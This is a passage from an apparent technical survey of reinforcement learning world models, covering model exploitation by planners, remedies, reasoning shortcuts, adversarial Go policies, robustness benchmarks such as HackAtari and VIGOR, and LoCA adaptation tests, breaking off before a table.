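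Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this planner overfitting, and others call it model exploitation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) gives an example from a task where a robot has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often failed by trying to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. The main problem was the planner's exploitation of the model near abrupt changes in the dynamics, such as this contact, rather than modelling the contact itself.

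*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. Apart from trivial cases, every model that doesn't rank all policies correctly is exploitable on any sufficiently rich set of policies, even one containing only policies that are close to the best. The theorem establishes only that a wrong ranking exists, and the error may be tiny or one that no agent would encounter.

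The paper therefore also limits how large the disagreement can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and the environment can't both prefer opposite policies by more than some margin m if

ε < m(1 − γ)²

At a discount of 0.99, a one-step error below 1 in 10,000 guarantees a disagreement of no more than 1 on a scale that goes up to 100. This condition is stricter than necessary.

Exploitation can be detected by comparing the return the agent predicts with the return it gets. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), the two stayed close on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. The paper suggests that short plans and replanning at every step protected the agent. New experience also helps, because an agent that tries an overrated plan gets data showing that the plan fails. An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, can't correct its errors this way.

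### What the remedies cost

Short rollouts leave less time for model errors to build up. In the analysis by Janner and colleagues, limiting rollouts to k steps from real states replaces one factor of 1 / (1 − γ) in the model-error term with k. With a discount γ of 0.99 and k = 5, the multiplier on the model's error falls from about 10,000 to 500.

A model-based agent that uses short rollouts has to judge everything after the rollout in some other way. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the rollouts give later steps no weight and the policy that does best in them considers only the immediate reward. Most agents add a learned estimate of later rewards at the end of the rollout, but that estimate can also be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a reliable short rollout doesn't establish safety over a longer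 period, because the harm may come after the rollout ends.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that short rollouts can cause the overestimation they are meant to prevent. At a discount of 0.99, the learned value at the end of a rollout keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 13% after 200, so an inflated value distorts the estimate less in a long rollout. The paper's agent routinely used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and stopped each one when the model became too uncertain. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

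**Ensembles** use several networks trained on the same task. The networks tend to disagree more where data is scarce, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. Janner and colleagues found that an ensemble combined with short rollouts was enough to prevent model exploitation in their tests, while *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concluded that ensembles alone were not enough. Ensembles need extra computing, and all the networks may make the same mistake, in which case the agent will treat a wrong prediction as reliable.

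**Penalties for uncertainty** subtract some multiple of the disagreement between the networks' predictions from the predicted reward, which keeps the agent near familiar actions. Ni and colleagues show the drawback with two slot machines. The recorded data covers only machine A, which pays out half the time, and the networks' predictions differ about ten times as much for machine B. If the networks predict an average payout of 0.5 for both machines, with a disagreement of 0.03 for A and 0.3 for B, subtracting the disagreement leaves 0.47 for A and 0.2 for B. The agent therefore always plays A, even if B pays out 90% of the time.

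Without the penalty, the agent tried B briefly and then settled on the better machine. It gained much more from this when B was better than the little it lost when B was worse. Across 33 sets of recorded data, mostly from simulated robots, the approach performed about as well as leading cautious methods. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, because copying it was then a bad option. The penalty may still be worthwhile where a single bad trial could injure someone.

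### Correct rules, false facts

The exact rules in the Concept-Grounded World Model of Andreoni and colleagues prevent drift, but they can't correct a mistake in reading the first image. Suppose the encoder reads one lava cell in Two Rooms as empty floor. The rules, applied correctly to that wrong input, then allow the agent to walk across the cell, which stays "safe" in every later step of the plan. Andreoni and colleagues observe that any plan the agent finds is automatically safe because the rules end the episode when the agent touches lava, but this holds only if the encoder recognises all the lava.

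Errors carried over in this way in NeSy-MM, which had the correct rules but started from partly wrong concepts. Such a plan looks flawless to an observer, who can find the error only by comparing the listed facts with the image.

When an agent lacks a concept it needs, checking its facts for errors won't reveal the problem. For example, a Ms. Pacman agent with no concept for the maze's layout can flee from a ghost that is behind a wall, even though every fact on its list is correct.

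Rules can also be incomplete even when no concept is missing. The reward machine for fetching coffee has no arrow for spilling it. If the robot spills the coffee, the machine stays in the state "has coffee" and still gives a reward of 1 at the office. The robot then has no incentive to learn to carry the cup carefully, and its training record shows a perfect score.

### Rules satisfied by the wrong concepts

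An encoder that learns its concepts from rules and a few outcome labels can satisfy all of them with concepts that mean the wrong thing. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose a door opens when exactly one of two levers is up. Each training image comes with a label for whether the door opened, but none for the levers. An encoder that reads every lever upside down gets every label right:

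| Real levers | Encoder's reading | Rule's prediction | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, up | Down, down | Closed | Closed |
| Up, down | Down, up | Open | Open |
| Down, up | Up, down | Open | Open |
| Down, down | Up, up | Closed | Closed |

The training error is zero even though the encoder misreads every lever in every image. Watching the levers move may not expose the mistake either. If the agent's only action is to flip a lever, the encoder reads a real change from up to down as a change from down to up, which also fits the rule.

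The fault appears when the agent uses the concept for something else. Suppose people add the rule that the floor is electrified when both levers are up. The agent misreads this position as both levers down and walks onto the floor. Its explanation, "both levers are down, so the floor is safe", follows from the rules.

More knowledge can remove the shortcut. If the agent also has an action that always leaves a lever up, the upside-down encoder's output will contradict the rule for that action. A few images with labelled levers would also expose the encoder's error. Both remedies require more human work, and people have to suspect the ambiguity first. Andreoni and colleagues assumed complete rules and warn that weaker knowledge may introduce reasoning shortcuts.

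### Correct rules and search can still lose

An agent with correct rules and facts can still fail to find a good plan. In Two Rooms, the symbolic agent failed on some solvable levels, mostly ones that needed long plans.

KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human, searches with the exact rules of the game and uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It let KataGo build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, rather than winning by playing Go well. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late.

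KataGo had a correct model of which moves were legal and how each one changed the board. But a search can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it relies on the network's evaluations of the positions where it stops. If the network wrongly evaluates a whole class of positions, the same error appears in many branches, so averaging over them doesn't cancel it. More search weakened the attack but didn't eliminate it. Human players also learned the strategy and used it, unaided, to beat strong Go programs.

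Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring strategy. The defended programs had learned to handle particular attacks without fully correcting the underlying misjudgement.

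These opponents could practise against a fixed program for as long as they needed, which most real environments don't allow. The results therefore show little about how often KataGo fails in ordinary play, but they do show that a program with superhuman average strength, exact rules and deep search can still be beaten in simple, repeatable ways.

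## Which holds up best when a familiar task is altered?

KataGo's opponents looked for positions that it would misjudge, but most changes an agent meets are not designed to defeat it. A light moves, an enemy is missing, or a block is a different size. Researchers have tested many agents under such changes, usually without retraining them. Object-based agents coped well with new colours, and training on altered images helped neural agents both with and without a world model. Neither a world model nor a readable policy reliably protected agents by itself.

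### Atari games made easier

HackAtari, a set of altered Atari games, allows a broad comparison of neural and symbolic knowledge. Its software alters each game by overwriting values in the game's memory during play. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 the set had more than 200. None of the agents in these tests has a world model.

Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. Failure in an easier game suggests that the agent never learned what the original game seemed to require, whereas an agent that fails in a harder game may just lack the skill for it. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother climbs up to her joey, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In Pong, they made the opponent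 stand still whenever the ball was moving towards the agent.

The study tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. The agents had trained only on the original games, and most had trained for 200 million frames, 500 times as much play as in Atari 100k. The table gives scores before and after each change for three neural agents. IMPALA is a model-free agent that learns from many copies of a game running in parallel.

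| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Pong: opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

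IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games used for the main comparison, and the other neural agents did worse. Its average score on the altered games still stayed above the human reference, which comes from professional game testers, because IMPALA started far above that reference in some games and improved in a few others. In an altered version of Asterix, for example, its score rose from 3,543 to 240,218.

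The zeros in Kangaroo have a particular cause. The agents had learned to earn points by punching enemies instead of reaching the joey, so without enemies they earned nothing. Delfosse and colleagues had already checked whether an agent could learn such altered games at all, by training PPO on them from scratch for 10 million frames:

| Change | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
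|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: player has one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pacman: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

PPO could learn the first three altered games, so their difficulty doesn't explain the drops. In Kangaroo, however, even an agent trained without enemies never found the way to the joey. The change made the game easier for people but removed the rewards that a learning agent finds first.

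### How people did on the same changes

Blüml and colleagues also recruited people to play 15 of the games and one altered version of each. Their paper lists 128 participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes.

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the altered version added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pacman with a different maze. All five neural agents tested on the altered Bank Heist scored 0.

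The comparison slightly favors the people, who could learn from their mistakes during the 15 minutes, whereas the agents couldn't learn at all. The participants had also just spent up to half an hour on the original game, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. But neither difference explains why an agent trained on 200 million frames can't cross a road when every car has stopped.

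### What object lists protect against

The symbolic agents in the comparison are SCoBots, which choose actions using named properties and relations. Blüml and colleagues also tested neural agents that receive lists of objects or simplified images of them. All these agents learned with PPO, so comparing them with ordinary PPO mainly tests the effect of the form of their inputs and policy.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of any agent, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes had very little effect on the object-based agents, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops, so an agent can have the right objects without having learned the right relations between them. The SCoBot that followed its opponent's paddle in Pong had the same weakness.

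The resistance to colour changes may come largely from the software that supplies the objects. It reads their positions from the game's memory, and turning a boxer red doesn't change the position stored there. An agent that had to find the boxer in an image could fail to do so, so this result shows the benefit of reliable perception more than that of rules.

The size of a drop also depends on how it is calculated. The study uses

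change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

where the random scores come from random play in the altered and original games. If random play gets 10 in both versions and an agent goes from 110 to 30, the change is (20 − 100) / 100 = −80%. At −100%, the agent is no better than random.

An agent whose score drops less can still play worse than one whose score drops more. When the shields moved in Space Invaders, PPO's raw score fell by 18% and IMPALA's by 28%, but IMPALA still scored seven times as much as PPO. Blüml and colleagues therefore warn against using the percentage drop to rank agents. SCoBots' 20% drop means they kept most of their original performance, but that may have been lower than a neural agent's.

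The study concludes that an agent's architecture affects its robustness more than its learning algorithm does. SCoBots' results support this, but IMPALA's are harder to interpret because the paper describes PPO's network as standard in the main text and as IMPALA-style in an appendix. IMPALA's advantage over PPO could therefore come from its network or from how it trains.

### New colours, lights and backgrounds

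*VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) compared neural agents with and without a world model on simulated robots controlled from camera images. The agents trained on ordinary images. The researchers then changed the colour of the robot or background, played a video in the background, moved the camera, or changed the position, colour or movement of the light.

The six DeepMind Control tasks, which include walking and balancing a pole, have a maximum score of 1,000. In the four Robosuite tasks, a robot arm must open a door, lift a cube, put a nut on a peg or insert a peg into a hole. The table gives mean scores under all the visual changes.

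| Agent | World model | Designed to resist visual changes | DeepMind Control | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 626 | 41 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | 635 | 64 |
| SimGRL | No | Yes | 710 | 40 |
| SVEA | No | Yes | 726 | 83 |
| SRM | No | Yes | 752 | 92 |
| Dr. G | Yes | Yes | 624 | 54 |
| HRSSM | Yes | Yes | 663 | 45 |
| DreamerV3 with VIGOR | Yes | Yes | 768 | 98 |
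| TD-MPC2 with VIGOR | Yes | Yes | 778 | 132 |

Neither family has a clear advantage among the first three agents. On DeepMind Control, model-free DrQ-v2 scores between the two agents with world models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. DreamerV3 leads DrQ-v2 by 9 points, but that margin depends heavily on one task, in which a robot finger must keep an object spinning. DreamerV3 scored 268 on it and DrQ-v2 scored 722. Without that task, DreamerV3's lead would grow to about 100 points, and TD-MPC2 would still come last.

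Training for robustness made a bigger difference than the choice of agent. VIGOR, a training method that works with an existing world-model agent, raised TD-MPC2's score by 178 points on DeepMind Control and 92 on Robosuite, and DreamerV3's by 132 and 34. The largest gaps among the three ordinary agents were 36 and 24. Comparing an agent with and without VIGOR is also cleaner than comparing families, because the underlying agent stays the same.

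Designing a method to resist visual changes does not guarantee better results. Dr. G has such a design and a world model, but it scored slightly below ordinary DreamerV3 on both sets of tasks.

### Training a world model to ignore appearances

Park and colleagues argue that visual changes can harm a world-model agent in two ways. An altered image first produces an unfamiliar latent state, and the resulting error then carries into every later prediction and builds up, as in any long rollout. A model-free agent has only the first problem, but its decision may still be badly wrong, as DrQ-v2's scores show.

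VIGOR tries to fix both problems during training. It shifts every image slightly and blends half of them with unrelated photographs. One objective is to minimise

‖d(z, a) − z_next‖²

where z is the latent state for an image that may contain a blended photograph, d is the world model's prediction after action a, and z_next is the latent state for the next image without a photograph. The world model therefore learns to predict the same future whether or not a photograph covers the scene. A second objective pulls the latent states for the blended and unblended versions of the same image towards each other.

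The researchers removed each objective in turn on two tasks from each set. Without the first, the agent kept 89% of its performance on DeepMind Control but only 46% on Robosuite. Without the second, it kept 93% on DeepMind Control and 88% on Robosuite. Correcting the predictions therefore mattered more in Robosuite, where the visual changes are more severe. This fits the argument about accumulating errors.

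When the researchers applied stronger alterations to the whole batch, without the slight shifts, performance on DeepMind Control fell to 48% of VIGOR's. The agent seems to need some nearly normal images as a stable target.

These tests are zero-shot in that the agents never trained in the altered environments, but training on images blended with photographs gives an agent some preparation for a strange background. SimGRL, which uses a similar kind of blending, did best on the hardest background videos. VIGOR remained robust when the researchers replaced the photographs with other types of alteration, so its benefit doesn't depend entirely on training images that resemble the test backgrounds. It still struggled when the camera rotated.

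VIGOR's lead over SRM on Robosuite is also smaller by the interquartile mean (16%) than by the mean (44%). Much of the mean comes from one task, peg insertion, where VIGOR scored 333. It scored only 16 at putting a nut on a peg, so even the best agent was far from reliable.

Learning quickly didn't make an agent robust. In a test with a tenth of the training, TD-MPC2 performed best on the unaltered DeepMind Control tasks, with VIGOR just behind. Under visual changes, TD-MPC2 fell to the middle of the ranking and VIGOR came first.

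### Robustness to one change may not carry over to another

Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed the results of several model-free neural agents on RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark of visual changes. In the easiest Robosuite condition, DrQ-v2 lost about 90% of its training score, SRM about 40% and PIE-G, which uses a pretrained image network, about 30%. Since none of these agents has a world model, the differences must come from other parts of their design and training. The percentages are approximate because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs.

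Much of this advantage disappeared with a different model of robot arm, when all seven agents lost between 75% and 84% of their performance. In a driving simulator, SRM lost only 3% under mild changes of weather and light but 86% on new road layouts. Testing it only in different weather could have missed this weakness.

Wibowo and colleagues also changed one factor at a time in their own experiment. DQN, PPO and A2C, another policy gradient method, had to find a target among ten obstacles on a 30-by-30 grid. After 250 episodes, the researchers made one of five changes, and the agents kept learning for 150 more. Each result therefore combines the immediate loss of performance with later learning, so this isn't a zero-shot test.

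The paper gives DQN's average success rate over the whole run, from which one can work out how far each change lowered it in the last 150 episodes:

| What changed | DQN's shortfall compared with no change |
|---|---|
| The agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions | 55 percentage points |
| Episodes started on the right side instead of the bottom | 44 |
| Smaller reward for the target, larger cost per step | 25 |
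| The obstacles began to move | 19 |
| The agent's action values became coarsely rounded | 13 |

PPO, by contrast, declined most with the moving obstacles and only slightly with the shifted view. All three agents are neural and model-free, so even agents of the same kind can have different weak points.

### New goals for a world model

In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested their own reproduction of DINO-WM, an agent that plans with a world model built on the features of a pretrained image network. They used the Push-T task, in which the agent has to push a T-shaped block into a target position, and allowed it 50 steps to reach goals that required at least 25.

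| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Goals from expert demonstrations | 94% |
| Goals from random behaviour | 12% |
| Changed colours | 10–20% |
| Changed sizes | 4–16% |
| Changed shapes | 8–18% |
| Target outline moved | 4% |

In the second row, the scene and its physics were unchanged, but the goals were states that a random policy had reached instead of states from an expert's demonstration. The world model was useful only for goals like those an expert would reach, although a world model can in principle serve any goal.

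The colour results also show that a pretrained image network doesn't guarantee robustness to new appearances, since recolouring only the block reduced success to 18%. Maes and colleagues didn't test a model-free agent on these changes, so their results can't show whether planning helped or hurt the agent's robustness.

### New physics for a world model

Changing a task's physics tests a world model more directly, because the model's predictions become wrong even if the images look familiar. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) varied gravity and string length in a task where an agent swings a ball into a cup (*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*). All their agents were versions of DreamerV3, so the comparison is between ways a world model can get information about the physics.

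The ordinary version trained across a range of conditions and had to detect differences between them through its general memory. Two other versions received the true gravity and string length as extra inputs. The researchers' agent, DALI, used a separate network to estimate the conditions from its recent observations and actions. This network was trained to improve predictions of the next observation.

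Within the training range, all the agents scored between 0.92 and 0.95. Training covered gravity from about half to one and a half times Earth's. The harder test went down to a tenth of Earth's gravity and up to twice its strength, with similar extremes for the string:

| Source of information about the physics | Score from sensor readings | Score from images |
|---|---|---|
| General memory | 0.20 | 0.14 |
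| True values, two versions | 0.23 and 0.28 | 0.19 and 0.24 |
| DALI's estimate | 0.37 | 0.27 |

DALI did nearly twice as well as ordinary DreamerV3, but it still lost more than half of its performance. Surprisingly, it also beat the agents that were given the true values. Röder and colleagues suggest that those agents had overfitted to the training values. Being given the strength of gravity helps an agent only if its world model has learned how gravity of that strength affects the ball.

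In a walking task where the researchers varied gravity and the strength of the robot's joints, the agents' scores differed little. Outside the training range, DALI scored 0.78 and ordinary DreamerV3 scored 0.75. When the agents received images as input, one of those also given the true gravity and joint strength did best.

When people know what has changed, another option is to edit a symbolic world model by hand. In the changed-door test on Two Rooms, people rewrote the rule for the door, and the agent could plan with it immediately. People can't edit what DreamerV3 has learned about gravity so directly, but DALI didn't need anyone to specify that gravity had changed.

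### A fixed rule against six learned agents

Some policies need no learning at all. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, compared six model-free neural agents with a hand-written rule for running a web service. The controller decides how many copies of the service to run. Too many copies waste money, and too few make users wait. The rule is

copies needed = current copies × processor use (%) / 70

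rounded up and kept between 1 and 10. If four copies are running at 90%, the rule calculates 5.14 and asks for six. The learned agents trained for 50,000 steps on traffic that rose and fell at random, then faced five other traffic patterns without retraining.

The rule was the cheapest controller on every pattern, apart from agents that failed badly at the task. One of those, DDPG, cost less only because it always ran a single copy. The table compares how often the service was too slow or returned too many errors under the rule and under the two strongest learned agents:

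| Traffic | Rule | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random rises and falls (training pattern) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| Repeated bursts | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| One sudden spike | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 |

On bursts, PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule but cost 24% more. On sudden spikes, the rule had fewer violations than any learned agent, although the paper claims the learned agents had an advantage there. The units for violations are unclear, since one controller has 989 in a 240-step evaluation, so only the relative sizes are informative.

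Zhang and colleagues think the rule succeeded partly because it was never trained on any traffic pattern and so couldn't overfit to one. It also contains useful human knowledge, since processor use is a good sign of demand and a target of 70% leaves room for small increases. The rule reacts only to current use, which may be why it did badly on bursts.

The study shows that comparing only learned agents can miss the best option. It doesn't show that neuro-symbolic agents are more robust than neural ones, because the rule involved no learning and the task suited a simple formula. The researchers also acknowledge that the learned agents had little training.

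### Why the results don't add up to a ranking

None of these studies trained a neural model-free agent, a neural model-based agent and a neuro-symbolic agent on the same task with matched training, so their results can't simply be combined. SCoBots lost less performance than PPO in altered Atari games, and TD-MPC2 did about as well as DrQ-v2 on altered robot tasks. This doesn't show that SCoBots would hold up better than TD-MPC2, because no agent was in both comparisons and the tasks, changes and measures all differed.

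The tests of Concept-Grounded World Models come closest to comparing neural and symbolic knowledge in agents that both have world models, but only the symbolic agent was given the rules of its world.

A matched study would need agents with neural knowledge and agents with symbolic knowledge, each with and without a world model. All of them would need the same observations and the same amount of real experience, and the researchers would have to report scores before and after several kinds of change. Giving every agent the same robustness training would also help, since VIGOR changed the scores more than the choice of family did.

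Human knowledge is the hardest thing to match between methods. Researchers could give DreamerV3 the same object lists as a SCoBot, which would separate the effect of perception from that of a readable policy. It is less obvious how to give DreamerV3 a written rule about doors. They could turn the rule into extra training examples, but the result would then depend on how many examples they counted as equivalent to one rule.

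## Which notices a change, and which recovers from it?

An agent that does badly just after a change may still recover if it keeps learning. How fast it recovers depends on whether it can apply one new fact to states it hasn't revisited. Several well-known agents with world models failed a simple test of this ability, although world models seem well suited to it.

### The corridor after the change

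Suppose the reward at the left exit of the corridor drops from 4 to 1, so that moving right is now the best action in all five cells. Someone then repeatedly puts the agent in cell 1 and sends it out through the left exit. The agent experiences the new reward but doesn't visit any other cell.

An agent that updates only the action it took learns that left is now worth 1 in cell 1. Its other nine values stay as they were, and all but one of them are now too high. An agent that replans over the whole corridor gets very different numbers:

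| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, one value updated | 1.00 | 3.60 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Right, one value updated | 3.24 | 2.92 | 2.62 | 2.36 | 2.00 |
| Left, replanned everywhere | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
| Right, replanned everywhere | 1.31 | 1.46 | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

With one value updated, the agent steps right from cell 1, because 3.24 is more than 1. In cell 2 it steps back left, because 3.60 is more than 2.92. It moves between the two cells and earns nothing until further learning corrects the other values. An agent that had missed the change would have walked left and collected the reward of 1.

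The agent that replans has to correct one of the ten entries in its world model, "cell 1, left: exit, reward 4", by changing the reward from 4 to 1. Five sweeps starting from 0 then produce the lower half of the table. The agent goes right from every cell without having taken a real step outside cell 1.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues turned this situation into a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two exits with the same rewards as the corridor. The test has three phases:

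1. The agent trains everywhere. One exit gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2.
2. The reward of 4 drops to 1. The agent trains only in a small zone around that exit, which it can't leave without ending the episode.
3. The agent trains everywhere again, with the new rewards.

Nobody tells the agent when a phase begins. The original test measured how much more training the agent needed in phase 3:

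regret = Σ (1 − f) · Δ

Here f is the fraction of test episodes in which the agent reaches the exit worth 2 within a time limit, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. Regret is 0 if the agent already heads for the correct exit when phase 3 begins. The table gives regret in thousands of steps. The "from scratch" column is for agents that learned the new task without the first two phases.

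| Task | Agent | World model | From scratch | After the local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | Q-learning | No | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Grid world | Replans for the current state only | Yes | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Grid world | Replans for all states | Yes | 7.29 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ) | No | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero | Yes | 15.21 | 2.24 |

In Mountain Car, an underpowered cart has to build up speed to climb a hill. MuZero learned the new task from scratch more slowly than Sarsa(λ), a model-free relative of Q-learning, but needed less than a third as much training after the local change. It still fell short of the ideal of 0, even with the best of several settings that van Seijen and colleagues tried. PlaNet, which plans each action with a learned latent model, never learned the task, so they couldn't measure how well it adapts.

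The agent that replanned for all states still had a regret of 0 when it learned its world model ten times more slowly. Unlike tests on a single task, LoCA therefore measures adaptation separately from learning speed.

### Three similar methods, one of which adapts

Any agent can relearn a task once it can go everywhere again, so the amount of training in phase 3 is hard to interpret. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) therefore also tests agents during phase 2, from starting points across the whole environment. An agent passes if its return is close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2.

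One study compared three model-based methods in a grid world where a quarter of the moves go in a random direction. All three methods store their world models as tables and update the value of one state after each real step.

| What the world model predicts | State whose value the agent updates | Adapts in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | Chosen at random from all states | Yes |
| One step ahead | The current state | No |
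| Two steps ahead | Chosen at random from all states | No |

The methods did about equally well in phase 1. The problem in the corridor arises because the agent updates only its current state, so it never recalculates values outside the zone where it is trapped.

The two-step model fails because its predictions depend on the old policy. Suppose it learned the corridor while the agent always walked left. Its entry for stepping right from cell 3 predicts that the agent will be back in cell 3 two steps later, because the agent used to turn round in cell 4. That was correct under the old policy, but it omits the route to the right exit. Choosing states at random doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong consequences for them.

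Sarsa(λ) also failed to adapt, but it scored higher in phase 2 than the two model-based methods that failed. It kept going to the old exit and collecting the reward of 1, while they mostly moved back and forth.

van Seijen and colleagues had found a related trade-off. A model that predicted five steps ahead learned a new task faster than a one-step model, with a regret of 34.51 against 42.98. After a local change, its regret was 34.77 and the one-step model's was 1.68. A design that speeds up learning on one task can therefore slow down recovery when the task changes.

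### Why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on a simulated two-jointed arm. The agents saw images and had to hold the tip of the arm on one of two targets. Both agents did well in phase 1 and failed in phase 2.

The cause was the replay memory that supplies the world model's training data. When the agents kept all their old experience, the memory contained many records of the old reward, and the world model kept predicting too high a reward for the changed target. When the memory was emptied at the change and refilled with 50 episodes of random behaviour, DreamerV2 learned the new reward correctly. But it then trained only in the zone around that target, and its reward predictions for the rest of the environment became badly wrong, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

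A large memory therefore keeps outdated facts, but making it smaller loses facts that are still true. MuZero's difficulty may have a different cause. Wan and colleagues think it comes partly from updating values only for states the agent actually visits, as their second tabular method does.

### Forgetting only what is out of date

One remedy is to delete old experience only where new experience replaces it. In the corridor, a new record of leaving cell 1 for a reward of 1 would replace an old record from cell 1, and the records from cells 2 to 5 would stay.

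Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues built such a memory in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023). A network first learns from random exploration which states are only a few actions apart. When the agent stores a new step and already has enough examples from nearby states, it deletes the oldest of them. With this memory, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural version of Dyna all passed. In Mountain Car, the memory held about 30,000 steps, while the agent with the best ordinary memory failed despite storing 4.5 million.

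Some agents with large ordinary memories also came close to passing in a small grid world, but only for a while, so a single test at the right moment would have made them look adaptive. New records gradually outnumbered the false ones, and the agents did well until the useful old records disappeared too.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the world model instead. Its agents group states by reward and have a separate reward predictor for each group. When a classifier flags a reward as abnormal, the agent discards the old data for that group and retrains only that predictor. These agents adapted faster than those with local forgetting, including in versions with noisy rewards and a zone that became slippery. Ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer failed again.

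Both remedies are closely matched to the test. Grouping states by reward works well when there are two exits and nothing else of interest. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues considered only changes in reward, in environments that are easy to explore, and stopped updating their measure of distance early in training. If a wall were added, two neighbouring states could end up far apart, and the measure would be wrong.

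These studies don't show whether DreamerV3 or later agents pass, because their Dreamer results come from DreamerV2 or an unspecified version. A wider review by Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, lists ten abilities for an agent that learns throughout its life, including retaining useful skills and revising its world model. They knew of no published test in which one agent showed all ten.

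### When the world model remembers and the policy forgets

An agent with an accurate world model can still fail if the policy that depends on it goes wrong. In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in turn and kept all the agent's experience. In all three runs, the agent lost its skill at the second task, where its return fell to between 0.25 and 0.51. But its world model still distinguished rewarded from unrewarded steps in that task about as well as it had just after learning the task.

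Nijjer froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using only predicted rollouts. DreamerV3's normal training method failed in all three runs, and in one of them it also damaged the agent's skill at another task. A simpler method restored the skill in all three runs within 7,500 updates, without any new real steps. The agent generated rollouts, scored them with its world model and learned to copy the best quarter.

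When the agent rehearsed earlier tasks this way throughout training, it kept all four skills in every run. The experiment tested a return to old tasks, so it isn't a LoCA test, but it shows that correcting the world model may not correct an agent like DreamerV3, which acts from a separately trained policy.

### A rule changes quickly, a policy slowly

A symbolic world model can change after a single observation. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) introduced WorldCloner, which learns rules that each cover a range of states. In the corridor, one rule could be "if the cell is between 2 and 5 and the agent steps left, the cell number falls by 1".

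Suppose a wall then goes up between cells 2 and 3. The agent tries to step left from cell 3 but stays where it is. WorldCloner would split the old rule so that it covers cell 2 and cells 4 to 5, and add a rule that stepping left from cell 3 has no effect. It doesn't need any past observations to do this.

But WorldCloner chooses its actions with a neural policy trained by PPO, and that policy still has to relearn. After a change, 60% of its training rollouts are real and 40% come from the updated rules. Balloch and colleagues counted the real steps each agent took to reach 95% of its final performance in two grid worlds, averaged over three runs:

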